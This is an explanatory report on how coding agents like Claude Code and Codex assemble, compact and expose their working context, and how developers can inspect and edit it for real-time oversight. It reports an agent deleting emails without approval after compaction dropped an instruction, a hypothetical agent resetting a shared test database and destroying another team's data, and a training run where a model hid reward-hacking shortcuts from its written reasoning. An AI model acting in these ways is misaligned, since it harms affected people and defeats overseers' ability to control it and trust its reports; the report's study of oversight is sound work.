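# Inspecting and editing a coding agent's working context as real-time oversight

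## What a coding agent's working context contains

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, changing code and running commands. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent may then take dozens of steps before it reports back. Its action at each step depends on the model and on the working context, which is the text the model receives for that step. Besides the developer's request, this context includes standing rules, notes from earlier sessions, file contents and the output of commands.

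Some tools let developers see and change part of a coding agent's working context while the agent works. This could serve as real-time oversight, which means watching an agent as it works and being able to correct or stop it before its actions take effect. Whether it can depends first on what the working context contains and how it got there.

### The agent loop

The model itself only produces text. The software around it, the harness, turns that text into action. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes the harness as the layer that coordinates tools, context, safety rules and the saving of sessions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle as Codex runs it:

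1. The harness assembles the working context and sends it to the model as a sequence of tokens, units that are usually a word or part of one.
2. The model produces either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a directory.
3. If the model produced a tool call, the harness runs the tool and appends the call and its output to the context.
4. The harness sends the lengthened context back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message in place of a tool call.

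A turn is everything between the user's message and that closing message, and it can include hundreds of tool calls. Most other agents work much the same way. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven use this plain loop as their main control structure. The rest range from fixed pipelines to tree searches over candidate fixes.

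Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, and the model has no other record of the session. This makes the context an attractive place to intervene. If a user deletes a line, the model takes its next step without that line, except for any traces of it in later items.

The harness, however, usually adds text rather than rewriting it, because the provider can reuse earlier computation only for the opening text that the new input shares exactly with the old. When a user changes a permission setting mid-session, for example, Codex appends a message about the change and leaves the old message in place. Appending a correction avoids recomputing everything after the edited item, but the model then receives both the old statement and the new one.

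### Where the text comes from

Each separable piece of the working context is a context item, and different parties choose different items. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives token counts for an illustrative Claude Code session in which a developer asks the agent to fix a login bug, then to make a second fix related to session timeouts, and then to commit the work. The counts are the vendor's representative figures, not measurements of a real run, but they give a fair sense of the items' relative sizes. The table groups the counts by the items' origin.

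| Context item | Who chooses it | Tokens |
| :--- | :--- | ---: |
| System instructions | Vendor | 4,200 |
| Description of the computer and folder | Harness | 280 |
| Tool definitions (here only the names of external tools) | Vendor for built-in tools, user for added ones | 120 |
| Descriptions of optional skills | Vendor or user | 450 |
| Agent memory | Agent, in earlier sessions | 680 |
| Instruction files loaded at the start | User or the user's team | 2,120 |
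| Further rules loaded with matching files | User writes them, harness decides when | 670 |
| User's messages and commands | User | 885 |
| File reads | Agent | 6,900 |
| Search results and test output | Agent chooses the command | 1,800 |
| Messages from automatic scripts | User sets them up, harness runs them | 220 |
| Agent's own replies, edits and requests | Agent | 3,480 |
| Report from a helper agent | Helper agent | 420 |
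| **Total** | | **22,225** |

The harness loads 7,850 of these tokens before the developer types anything. The developer accounts for 885 tokens, of which the two typed requests make up 85, less than 0.5% of the total context. The rest of the 885 comes from a command the developer ran and a prepared set of instructions they invoked. The agent and its helper wrote or chose to read about 60% of the text. The helper also read 6,100 tokens of files in a separate context, and only its 420-token report entered the main one.

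Instruction files and agent memory are both plain text that persists between sessions, but they have different authors. A person writes an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. In Claude Code, the agent writes the memory notes, recording build commands it has learned or mistakes to avoid, and the harness loads up to the first 200 lines of them into each new session. A note can therefore affect a session even if nobody has looked at it since the agent wrote it. Codex gives each item in the context a role that sets its weight. In descending order, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. A project's standing rules have the user role, so they carry less weight than the message that describes the agent's permissions.

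### Long and cluttered contexts

A session of 22,225 tokens fills about 11% of a 200,000-token window, and Anthropic now offers one-million-token windows on most of its current models. Short tasks seldom approach the limit. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) examined 4,988 bug-fixing runs by nine models and found that the context filled 1% to 16% of the window on average, depending on the model.

The best models also no longer have serious trouble finding one passage in a very long text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test in which the model must pick out one of eight near-identical items from a long conversation. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of up to a million, where its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.8%.

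The capacity of the context window is thus a poor guide to when a model will make mistakes. The other content in the window matters more. Liu (2026) separated the effects of length and content in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Liu hid a fact, such as a four-digit code belonging to "the river", among other text and asked the model for it, varying only the surrounding text while keeping the length and the fact's position constant. Neutral filler barely affected a model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose accuracy stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 up to 32,000 tokens. When statements in the same format as the fact replaced the filler, accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21.

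Most of the damage came from statements that gave a different code for the same river. In contexts of 2,048 tokens, a single such rival cut the probability of the right answer to about a quarter of its value in a short context, and six or more cut it to about 3%. The explanation lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Every token gets a score, and a higher score earns a larger share of the attention. If the evidence has the score $E$ and the other $n$ tokens have the scores $x_1$ to $x_n$, then the evidence receives

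$$\text{share} = \frac{\exp(E)}{\exp(E) + \exp(x_1) + \dots + \exp(x_n)}.$$

A thousand irrelevant tokens with low scores barely increase the denominator, while a few near-copies can halve the share. Across 126,473 trials, a measure based on this share accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, while length accounted for 2% to 8%.

Liu's models were tiny by current standards, and the size of the effect will not carry over to a system like GPT-6 Astra, though the underlying difficulty partly will. A better model can find both statements when two contradict each other, but if neither has a date or a source, the text alone doesn't show which is right.

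Researchers disagree about whether length alone harms performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that small models solved problems less well on longer inputs even when they could still recite the relevant facts. Liu objects to a related experiment that hid the filler from the model's attention but kept its positions. That procedure leaves gaps of a kind that never occur in training, and it lowered accuracy by 46 points, although the same filler did not reduce accuracy when left visible. But Liu also found that 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered a small model's score on a general knowledge test from 59.1% to 36.0%, so the objection does not rule out length effects in reasoning.

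*StateTape* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.8, on 48 large programming tasks. At 403 points just before the agent edited code, the study compared the context with the smallest set of material sufficient to finish the task. It found that 73.4% of the tokens were unnecessary. Most of this excess was stale, meaning that it described code the agent had since changed. The average context grew from 5,900 tokens before the first edit to 28,600 after the thirtieth, and the unneeded part grew with it. The context also lacked 58.5% of the material required for the next edit.

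This standard is strict, because an agent often has to read a file to find out that it is irrelevant. Still, more than half of all tokens described code that had since been changed or removed.

Removing text indiscriminately can make an agent less reliable. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine models chains of dependent steps and found that success fell faster with the number of steps when the models worked from a shortened history. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the failure rates describe a past generation. Newer agents hold up better. In *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026), accuracy often stayed level as tasks grew, except when agents had to merge two codebases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) offers a sensible measure, effective context length, which it defines as the largest context at which a model still meets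 a set level of reliability on a defined workload. Because this length depends on the workload, no single number fits every project.

### Compaction

When a session approaches the limit of the context window, the harness compacts it, replacing earlier parts with something shorter. Usually it asks the model to summarise the work so far, discards the conversation and continues from the summary. Some harnesses also delete old tool results by a fixed rule. Rombaut counted seven compaction strategies among the 13 agents. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) distinguishes summaries, which depend on predicting what the session will need later, from fixed rules, which treat every session alike without any prediction.

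In Anthropic's illustration, a summary of about 1,725 tokens replaces 14,375 tokens of conversation. The system instructions do not change, and the harness reloads the project's main instruction file and the agent's memory from disk. Rules tied to a particular folder leave the context until the agent next accesses a matching file. Anything the user said only in conversation remains in context if the summary includes it.

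This loss hardly shows in benchmark scores. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Task performance did not measurably change for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens. After compaction, an agent can reread its own files to recover what it was building, but it cannot recover a prohibition that existed only in the conversation.

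One of the tasks, rebuilding a program from its behaviour, came with three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the harness included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per compaction, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. The researchers could not attribute the cheating they saw to the lost rules, because it began before the first compaction.

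Salle and colleagues then extracted 269 instructions from 44 real sessions between developers and agents. Compaction lost 6.2% of the instructions about which features to build, compared with 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Automated judges assigned the categories. The overall loss was 19%, or 24.5% according to a second judge. This pattern is a problem for oversight because supervisors rely on instructions such as "do not touch this".

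*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that had been told to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user approved. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, when a scripted message prompted it to continue without authorising any deletion, it deleted emails in 30 of 100. In 28 of those 30, the compaction summary had omitted the instruction. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model well behind the current best, so the rate is weak evidence of how often leading products would do this, but the test shows how losing an instruction in compaction can lead to an unwanted action.

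In September 2026, OpenAI introduced an experimental Codex feature that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows. The agent can then recover a lost instruction if it searches for it.

### Changing the context, approving actions and reviewing code

A context edit is a user's addition, removal, correction or reordering of context items. It can influence every later step, but only through how the model responds to the changed context. Correcting a note, for example, may make a harmful command less likely but not impossible. Experiments are needed to determine how far edits change behaviour.

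An approval prompt lets the user allow or refuse one proposed action. Bui's agent, OpenDev, keeps approvals in a separate layer from the instructions in the model's text, so that one can still work if the other fails. If the user refuses a command, the harness does not run it, whatever the context contains. But any mistaken premise behind the command stays in the context, and the agent may propose another action based on it.

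Reviewing finished code happens even later. It can catch a bad change before the team adopts it, but it cannot undo a command the agent has already run against a live system.

### The test database

A hypothetical example illustrates these differences. A coding agent's memory contains the note "The test database may be reset at any time." The note was correct when the agent wrote it, but last month another team began to rely on that database, and nobody updated the note. A developer now asks the agent to fix some failing tests.

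The harness loads the note into the agent's context before the developer types anything. When the agent runs the tests, it finds records that the tests don't account for. The simplest fix is to reset the database, which the note permits, so the agent does it. The tests then pass, but the reset has deleted the other team's data. A developer who reviews the code afterwards may find nothing wrong, because the damage is in the database.

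Better context cleanup by the harness would probably not have helped. Yu and colleagues' method detects stale text by tracking the agent's own changes to the code, but here the agent changed nothing. The note became wrong because of a decision made elsewhere, and the context contains no conflicting statement that could alert the model to the error. Compaction would not remove the note either, because Claude Code reloads memory from disk. It would be more likely to remove a developer's warning, given in conversation, to leave the database alone.

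A person who knew about the other team could correct the note in seconds, but only if they looked at it before the reset and saw why it mattered. If the note is 12 tokens long, it makes up about 1/1,850 of a context like Anthropic's. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading the agent's memory would take about two minutes and reading the whole context more than an hour. Could a user who can see and edit the note prevent the harm in time, and how much attention would that take?

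## What users can see of the context, and what stays hidden

A developer has to find the stale note about the test database before they can correct it, but a coding agent's normal screen may not show it. In the illustrative Claude Code session, Anthropic marks which items appear in the developer's terminal. Only 3,665 of the 22,225 tokens, about a sixth, appear in full. These are the developer's requests, the agent's replies and edits, and the output of one command the developer ran. Another 10,490 tokens, mostly files and test output, appear only as one-line notices such as "Read auth.ts". The remaining 8,070 don't appear, and they include the system instructions, the team's instruction files, messages from automatic scripts and the agent's memory, which contains the note.

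### Displays from coarse to fine

A developer who wants to see more can start with a token meter, which shows how full the context window is. The meter doesn't show whether the contents are accurate, since a 12-token note adds the same amount to the total whether it is right or wrong.

A breakdown by category shows how many tokens each part of the context uses. *Understanding Claude Code's /context command* (Willems, 2026) reproduces one from a session with 17,000 tokens in use, including 3,200 for the system instructions and 11,600 for the built-in tools. In Anthropic's illustration, memory would be one of the categories. The developer would learn that the agent has some memory and might open it out of curiosity, but a token count doesn't show that one of the notes is wrong.

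A list of loaded files and rules helps more, because it names the memory file, which the developer can open to read the note. But the file may differ from what the model received. Claude Code loads only the beginning of a long memory file when the session starts, so a note further down would be missing from the context. If a colleague corrected the note an hour into the session, the context would still hold the old version.

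The full text sent to the model is more useful for working out what went wrong than for preventing it. It would certainly contain the note, and a developer who thought to search for "database" would find the note in seconds. But a developer with no particular suspicion would have to read for more than an hour, and the agent would have finished by then.

A preview would show an item before the model acts on it. For a single step, a preview can be exact, because the harness has the complete text ready when it sends the request. It can't be exact much further ahead, because the model chooses each file after seeing the results of earlier steps. For the stale note, the ideal preview would be a short list of the memory notes about to enter the context, so that the developer would see the note early and among few other items. A preview of only the notes that will affect the next action would be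 even shorter, but the harness would have to predict which notes the model will use.

Approval prompts already preview actions, but the prompt for the reset would show only the command, not the note that made it seem harmless.

### Four products compared

Claude Code and Codex run mainly in a terminal. Cursor is a code editor built around an AI agent, and GitHub Copilot is an assistant that also works as an agent inside Microsoft's VS Code editor. The comparison is based on Anthropic's guide, OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*, Microsoft's *Your first agent session* and answers from Cursor's staff on the company's forum. The Claude Code and Codex details date from May 2026. The last column is based on the assumption that each product keeps the note in some form of memory.

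| Product | Meter | Breakdown | Named items | Does it reveal the note? |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Code | On request, with `/context` | By category | `/memory` lists the instruction and memory files loaded at the start | Only the name of the file that contains it |
| Codex | On request, with `/status`, or always visible in the footer | None among the listed commands | Commands list external tools, automatic scripts and configuration layers | No; `/memories` only turns memory on or off |
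| Cursor | Usage circle in the editor | By category, with the conversation split by turn | A user reports that the circle no longer names attached files | No |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Indicator in the chat panel | System instructions, tool definitions, messages and tool results | The chat panel shows each tool call | Only if the agent fetches the note with a tool call, and then perhaps not its text |

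None of these displays shows the full text. Logs and debugging tools can show more, and developers can sometimes study the harness itself. Codex is open source, so anyone can read the code that assembles its context. Rombaut excluded Claude Code and Cursor's backend from the comparison of 13 agents because their source code was not available.

Cursor introduced its breakdown of context usage in May 2026, according to *Cursor Adds Agent Context Usage Breakdown* (2026). In the forum thread *Context window contents visualizer*, staff called it a first iteration focused on categories. A user complained in *Context Usage Breakdown* that hovering over the usage circle used to show which files were attached but no longer did. Staff replied that they were working on a way to inspect the context in more detail.

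Users have to learn what each category contains. Cursor staff explain in *Tools context to high with no plugins and no MCPs* that the "Tools" category contains the definitions of built-in tools, which the model receives on every turn. External tools that a user connects have a separate category. According to a staff answer in *Abnormal token count at context usage report/conversation*, the "Rules" category includes the full text of rules that always apply, but only a short description of those the agent may choose to read. If the agent reads one of these, Cursor counts its text as conversation. A developer who checks only "Rules" could therefore miss some of what the agent is following.

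Codex can keep its meter in view throughout a session, and Copilot's breakdown is live. But a command that a developer queues while Codex is working runs only after the current turn ends, and the database might be gone by then. All these displays also depend on developers looking at them, which developers rarely do.

The vendors designed these displays mainly to help users manage space and cost. Claude Code's breakdown comes with suggestions for reducing token use, and Microsoft presents the categories as a budget. The Cursor user who asked for more detail wanted token counts and timings for each prompt, to help manage costs. A budget display draws attention to the largest items, so a user could easily miss the stale note, which is tiny. A display meant for oversight would do better to show who wrote each item, when, and whether anyone has checked it since.

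### What Cursor's users praise and criticise

*Developer Experiences with Cursor AI-native IDE* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2026) covers 14,714 posts written on Cursor's public forum between August 2023 and November 2025. The researchers labelled 1,000 posts by hand to develop a scheme of 34 topics, then had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, label the rest. The model also classified each post as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers checked 1,000 of those classifications and agreed with 81%.

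Context was the most common topic among both likes and dislikes, with 406 positive posts and 667 negative ones. The topic covers how Cursor indexes a codebase and retrieves text from it, as well as rules, documentation and chat history.

Context leads both lists largely because people wrote about it more than anything else, in 13.2% of all posts. About 34% of the posts on context were negative, compared with 44.7% of posts overall, and 21% were positive, compared with 17.8%. Users were much harsher about agent reliability, where 81% of posts were negative. Cursor's users therefore criticise context more often than most features, but they don't dislike it unusually strongly. Praise often came with a request, since 61% of all positive posts were in the forum's section for feature requests.

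This evidence bears only indirectly on whether users want a display of the context. The topic combines complaints about what Cursor retrieves with complaints about what it shows, and the data end six months before the breakdown appeared. People who post on a product's forum may also differ from those who quietly use it or give up on it. Still, Xue and colleagues found that users experience wrong or insufficient context as an interruption to their work, which suggests that many would use a display that helped them diagnose it. But forum posts cover only the failures that people notice, so they would miss cases like the database example, where the developer sees passing tests and has no reason to complain.

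### What the displays leave out

Some parts of the process would remain hidden even from a developer who read every line of a more detailed display.

The reasons for retrieval choices are among the things that stay hidden. When the agent reads a file, Claude Code shows the file's name but not why the agent chose it over others. Some choices follow a pattern that a person can check, as when Claude Code loads rules along with matching files. Others depend on the model, as in Cursor, where the model sees the description of an optional rule and decides whether to read the rest. If it wrongly skips the rest, the rule's text never enters the context or appears in the display. Users therefore can't tell from the display what is missing from the context, which in Yu and colleagues' study was often a great deal.

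Helper agents have their own contexts. In Anthropic's illustration, the helper works with 9,890 tokens, while the developer sees a brief notice that it is running and then its result. The helper starts without the main agent's memory or the earlier conversation, so it would not directly receive the stale note or a warning the developer had typed to the main agent. The main agent assigns the task in a message of about 120 tokens, which the terminal does not display. If the main agent wrote in that message that the database was safe to reset, it would pass the error to the helper without the developer seeing it. In Codex, by contrast, the user can switch to a helper's thread with the `/agent` command and inspect it.

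Providers also withhold some of the model's reasoning. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer or call a tool. OpenAI can return this reasoning to the harness in encrypted form, and the harness sends it back with later requests. The reasoning is then part of the working context, but neither the user nor the harness can read it.

Compaction can hide even more of the context. Claude Code displays a message that the conversation has been compacted, but does not show the summary in the terminal. Copilot users can influence the summary by specifying what to focus on when they compact a conversation.

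OpenAI returns compacted context that people cannot read. Its developer guide describes an encrypted item that carries the earlier state and reasoning forward in fewer tokens, and calls it "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Developers who use OpenAI's separate compaction service must pass the result on without removing anything. *Codex CLI Context Management Research*, an analysis of Codex's source code, found that Codex uses this service whenever OpenAI provides the model, and a different method with other providers.

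According to documentation quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, compaction keeps the user's messages readable and unchanged but combines the agent's messages, tool calls, tool results and encrypted reasoning into a single encrypted item. If this holds in practice, it should preserve any prohibition the user typed, the kind of instruction that Salle and colleagues found summaries often lose.

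The agent's mistakes are harder to deal with. Suppose the agent reads the stale note, concludes that the database is disposable, and says so in a message. Compaction then folds the message into the encrypted item. If the developer later corrects the note, they cannot read the item to check whether the old conclusion is still in it. They can add a message that contradicts the conclusion, but they would have to guess that this was necessary.

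### Present, used and reported

Even a complete and readable display of the context would show only that an item was present. Whether the model used the item and whether the agent reports having used it are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

A log of the request shows whether the stale note was present. To find out whether the model used it, someone has to rerun the agent from the same point without the note, preferably several times because a model's output varies. If the agent resets the database as often without the note, the note made no difference. The agent's report is just the text it writes, such as "The project notes permit a reset."

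The reasons an agent gives for an action may not match what influenced it. The agent might reset the database because the test instructions recommend it, and cite the note only as a justification. It might also rely on the note and never mention it. For this reason, Anthropic's alignment researchers treat a model's written reasoning with caution when they examine harmful behaviour. They also check how the behaviour changes in similar runs and when they remove parts of the setup.

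In reinforcement learning, a model receives rewards for successful attempts at a task, and it may learn to earn them with shortcuts, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Its written reasoning can reveal these shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

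Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to the frequency of words associated with cheating. Over the same period, features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common, so the reasoning looked cleaner while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less.

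The run was small, did not contribute to any production model, and concerned shortcuts in training rather than notes in an agent's memory. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a coding agent would fail to mention a note it relied on. At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts in some way, so a person reading the reasoning would have caught many of them. But ordinary users have little way of knowing whether a model's training included this kind of pressure, and the reasoning may not show it.

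The same caution applies when an agent cites the notes it has used. MemoSync, a research system for shared control over agent memory, offers both citations and audits. A citation can direct a developer to one line out of thousands, but if the model writes the citation, it is still only the model's own report of what it used. If the agent cites the stale note before it resets the database, the developer has good reason to check the note, but the note may have led to the reset even if the agent cites nothing.

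## How users edit the context

If a developer corrects the stale note about the test database in the memory file while Claude Code is working, the running session keeps its old copy until the developer clears or compacts the conversation or restarts the program. Anthropic describes this delay for the project's main instruction file, and the memory notes load in the same way.

The effect of a context edit therefore depends on which copy of the text it changes. The table lists nine kinds of edit and where users could make them as of November 2026. Two of the systems listed, Contextify and Pi, are not mainstream products. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Contextify, a research prototype that turns each chat message into an object the user can switch on or off. Pi is a harness that developers can extend with their own code, and perceptiontheory's *Context Sculpting*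 uses it to replace an agent's whole context between turns.

| Edit | What changes in the next model call | How long the change lasts | Where users can make it |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Add | New text appears at the end | Until a compaction or rollback removes it | Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Copilot |
| Pin | Nothing yet; the item stays when compaction removes others | Until the user unpins it | Claude Code and Cursor, by writing a standing rule |
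| Remove | One item is missing | Until the agent fetches the same text again | Contextify; Pi, with custom code |
| Rewrite | New wording replaces the old | Until a compaction or further edit | Contextify for any message; VS Code for the user's own requests |
| Exclude without deleting | One item is missing | Until the user includes it again | Contextify for messages; Claude Code for instruction files |
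| Branch | The model receives the shared history plus whatever the user adds on the branch | As long as the user works on the branch | Claude Code, Contextify |
| Roll back | Everything after the chosen point is missing | For the rest of the session | Claude Code, Copilot in VS Code |
| Compact with instructions | A summary replaces the messages | Until the next compaction | Claude Code, Copilot in VS Code |
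| Edit an instruction file or memory | Often nothing until the harness reloads the file | Across sessions | Claude Code with `/memory`, or any text editor |

### Adding and pinning

Adding text is the simplest edit, because the harness only has to append it. A developer usually does this by typing a message. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also lets a harness deliver an update mid-turn. The service keeps the completed work and includes the update when the model continues. A mid-turn warning could save the database, because one held until the end of the turn might arrive after the reset. The old note stays in the context, though, so the model receives both the note and the warning.

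Changing a source file after the agent has read it has a weaker effect, because the conversation keeps the version the agent read. At most, the harness appends a notice that the file has changed.

Pinning an item keeps it in the context when compaction replaces the text around it. In Claude Code, a developer can do this by moving an instruction from the conversation to the project's main instruction file, which the harness reloads from disk after every compaction. Cursor's always-applied rules serve a similar purpose. A developer who pins "Never reset the test database" no longer depends on a summary to preserve it. But pinned text takes up space in every later session, and any mistakes in it persist too.

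### Rewriting, removing and excluding

Changing something in the middle of a conversation is much harder. *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (Frank and Lund, 2025) describes chat interfaces, including Copilot's and Cursor's, in which users can't hide or reorder parts of the conversation. Where an interface lets users edit an earlier message, doing so typically erases everything after it.

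VS Code still works much like this. According to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*, a developer can edit an earlier request, but the editor then reverts the file changes from that request and all later ones before it sends the new version. Claude Code returns an earlier prompt to the input field when the developer rolls the conversation back to it. Both tools restart from an earlier point, and neither method lets the developer correct one of the agent's own statements and keep the rest.

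Editing the context is difficult partly because a tool call and its result are separate items linked by an identifier, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs reject a request that contains one without the other. If a developer deletes a misleading test result, the harness could either delete the call too or replace the result with a placeholder such as "output removed by the user". The placeholder is better for oversight because the context still shows that the agent ran the tests.

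Excluding an item hides it from the model but keeps it for the user, who can restore it later. A developer who suspects the database note but isn't sure could exclude it while they ask the other team. Claude Code has a setting, `claudeMdExcludes`, that skips whole instruction files, which helps when a large repository contains other teams' rules. To hide a single instruction, a developer can turn it into a comment, because Claude Code strips comments from CLAUDE.md files before loading them. The instruction stays in the file but won't be in the next session's context, though the agent can still see it if it opens the file itself.

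### Branching and rolling back

A branch copies the conversation up to a chosen point and continues separately. In Claude Code, `/branch` leaves the original session intact, so a developer can test whether a different instruction leads to a better plan. However, the agents in both conversations still act on the same test database.

Rolling back discards everything after a chosen point. Claude Code saves the state of the code before each of the developer's prompts, and its `/rewind` menu can restore the code, the conversation or both. The menu lists only prompts, so if the agent goes wrong at the 40th step of a 200-step turn, the developer has to give up the 39 good steps too.

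A rollback also undoes only some of what the agent has done. Anthropic warns that Claude Code cannot undo file changes made by shell commands and usually doesn't undo edits by helper agents. Microsoft gives a similar warning about completed terminal commands, deployments and changes to external services.

In the database example, if the agent has already reset the database and the developer rolls back to an earlier prompt, the deleted records stay deleted, but the conversation no longer contains any trace of the reset. The context for the next model call describes a database that still holds the other team's data. Unless the developer adds a message explaining what happened, the agent may mistake the empty tables for a new fault.

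The opposite mismatch occurs when a developer restores the files but keeps the conversation. Claude Code and Anthropic's toolkit for building agents both offer this option, and Anthropic notes that the toolkit leaves the conversation history intact. The context then includes edits that no longer exist on disk, and the agent may call a function that has disappeared. The agent can recover by rereading the file, but in the previous case it has no comparable way to discover that a table used to contain someone else's data.

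### Compacting with instructions

In Claude Code, a developer can type `/compact` followed by a focus, such as a particular bug, to summarise the conversation with that focus. They can also pick a message and summarise only what came before it or only what came after. A developer could ask for the summary to keep a prohibition, which is worth doing because summaries often lost such instructions in Salle and colleagues' study.

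Compaction can also replace older code excerpts in the context with current versions. According to Anthropic, once compaction is done, the harness rereads up to five of the files the agent has read or edited, choosing the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, the harness adds only a reference to its location.

Summarising is less dependable as a way to delete something. The developer can ask for a summary that omits the plan to reset the database, but the model writes the summary, and Claude Code doesn't show it in the terminal. When a developer summarises part of a conversation from the rewind menu, the original messages stay in the session's transcript, where the agent can still consult them.

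### Instruction files and stored notes

Edits to stored text last longest, but they take effect at different times. Claude Code loads instruction files in subfolders only when the agent works there, so a correction reaches the current session only if it is made before then. Similarly, a short memory index loads at the start, but the agent reads the detailed notes, which are in separate files, only when it needs them. If the database note is in one of those files, the developer may still have time to correct it before the agent reads it.

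If a memory file begins with a standard header, Claude Code also records when the agent wrote it. The developer could see from the date that the database note is old, but not that it is wrong.

Memory files stay on one machine, so correcting the note does not help a colleague whose agent wrote a similar one. A rule in the project's shared instruction file would reach the whole team, but it would conflict with any old notes, and Anthropic warns that the model may pick one arbitrarily when two instructions contradict each other. The developer should therefore both add the rule and delete the note. Even so, Anthropic calls such rules "context, not enforced configuration", and only testing can show how far agents follow them. Blocking the reset outright requires a permission rule or a script that the harness runs before each command.

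Claude Code's `/doctor prompt-audit` command searches instruction files for outdated or conflicting content and proposes changes, which take effect only if the developer asks for them. The list of what it audits by default includes instruction files, rules and similar material, but not the agent's own memory. Research systems such as MemoSync provide a separate interface for editing memory.

### What developers write into instruction files

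Researchers can study how people use this kind of edit because teams keep instruction files alongside their code. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,303 of these files from 1,925 GitHub repositories, written for Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. The median length ranges from 336 words for Codex to 535 for Copilot, so a typical file takes at most about two minutes to read.

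The researchers classified the contents of 332 of these files by hand. Most files explain how to do the work. Of the files, 75.9% include instructions about testing, 70.8% cover implementation details such as code style, and 68.1% describe the system's architecture. Only 14.8% discuss security and 14.5% performance. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues conclude that developers set few guardrails. That is fair for code quality, but the categories describe topics, so they don't show how many files forbid an agent to do something. For example, a rule against resetting a shared database might count as testing or as configuration.

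Between 59% and 67% of the files, depending on the product, changed in more than one commit (a saved set of changes). In a sample of 100 commits made after a file's creation, 66 added instructions, 32 reworded existing ones and 19 deleted some. The median commit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for all three products.

Developers add far more instructions than they remove, even though stale instructions need to be removed. The study did not check whether the remaining instructions were still correct, so deletions may be rare partly because few instructions had gone out of date. But teams share and review these files, and notes that an agent writes for itself on one developer's machine probably get less attention.

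### What a deletion leaves behind

By the time the developer finds the database note, the agent may have written a plan to reset the database. The plan is a separate context item, so deleting the note doesn't affect it. The table compares five repairs the developer could try in Claude Code before the reset.

| Repair | The old note | The plan based on it |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Correct the memory file | Stays for this session | Stays |
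| Correct the file, then compact | The corrected version replaces it | May survive in the summary |
| Correct the file, then clear the conversation | The corrected version replaces it | Disappears, along with all other messages |
| Roll back to before the plan | Stays, because it loaded before the first message | Disappears, but the agent may write it again |
| Type a correction | Stays, with a later message contradicting it | Stays, with a later message contradicting it |

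No single repair removes both the note and the plan while keeping the useful part of the conversation. The best choice is probably to correct the file for future sessions, roll back to before the plan, and type a warning for the current session. A developer in a hurry should type the warning first.

Some traces are harder to find. The agent may have written a script that resets the database before every test run, or passed the assumption to a helper. Searching the conversation for "reset" would find the plan but might miss a script that uses a different command. The order of events doesn't narrow the search either, because the note was loaded before the agent wrote anything.

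### The cost of an early edit

Editing old text also requires the provider to reprocess everything after the earliest change, even unchanged text.

Take a context of 120,000 tokens in which a user changes something at token 20,000. The provider has to reprocess about 100,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. Storing new text in the cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times the input price, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, which makes $10 per million. If $L$ is the length of the context, $p$ the position of the earliest change, $w$ the price of writing a token to the cache and $r$ the price of reading one, then

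$$\text{extra cost} = (L - p)(w - r) = 100{,}000 \times \frac{\$10 - \$0.20}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.98.$$

Reprocessing the 100,000 tokens costs $1.00, compared with 2 cents to read them from the cache. At OpenAI's published rates for GPT-6 Astra with shorter contexts, the same edit costs $1.25 instead of 10 cents. The next response also takes longer. From the following step on, the new version is in the cache and the price drops again.

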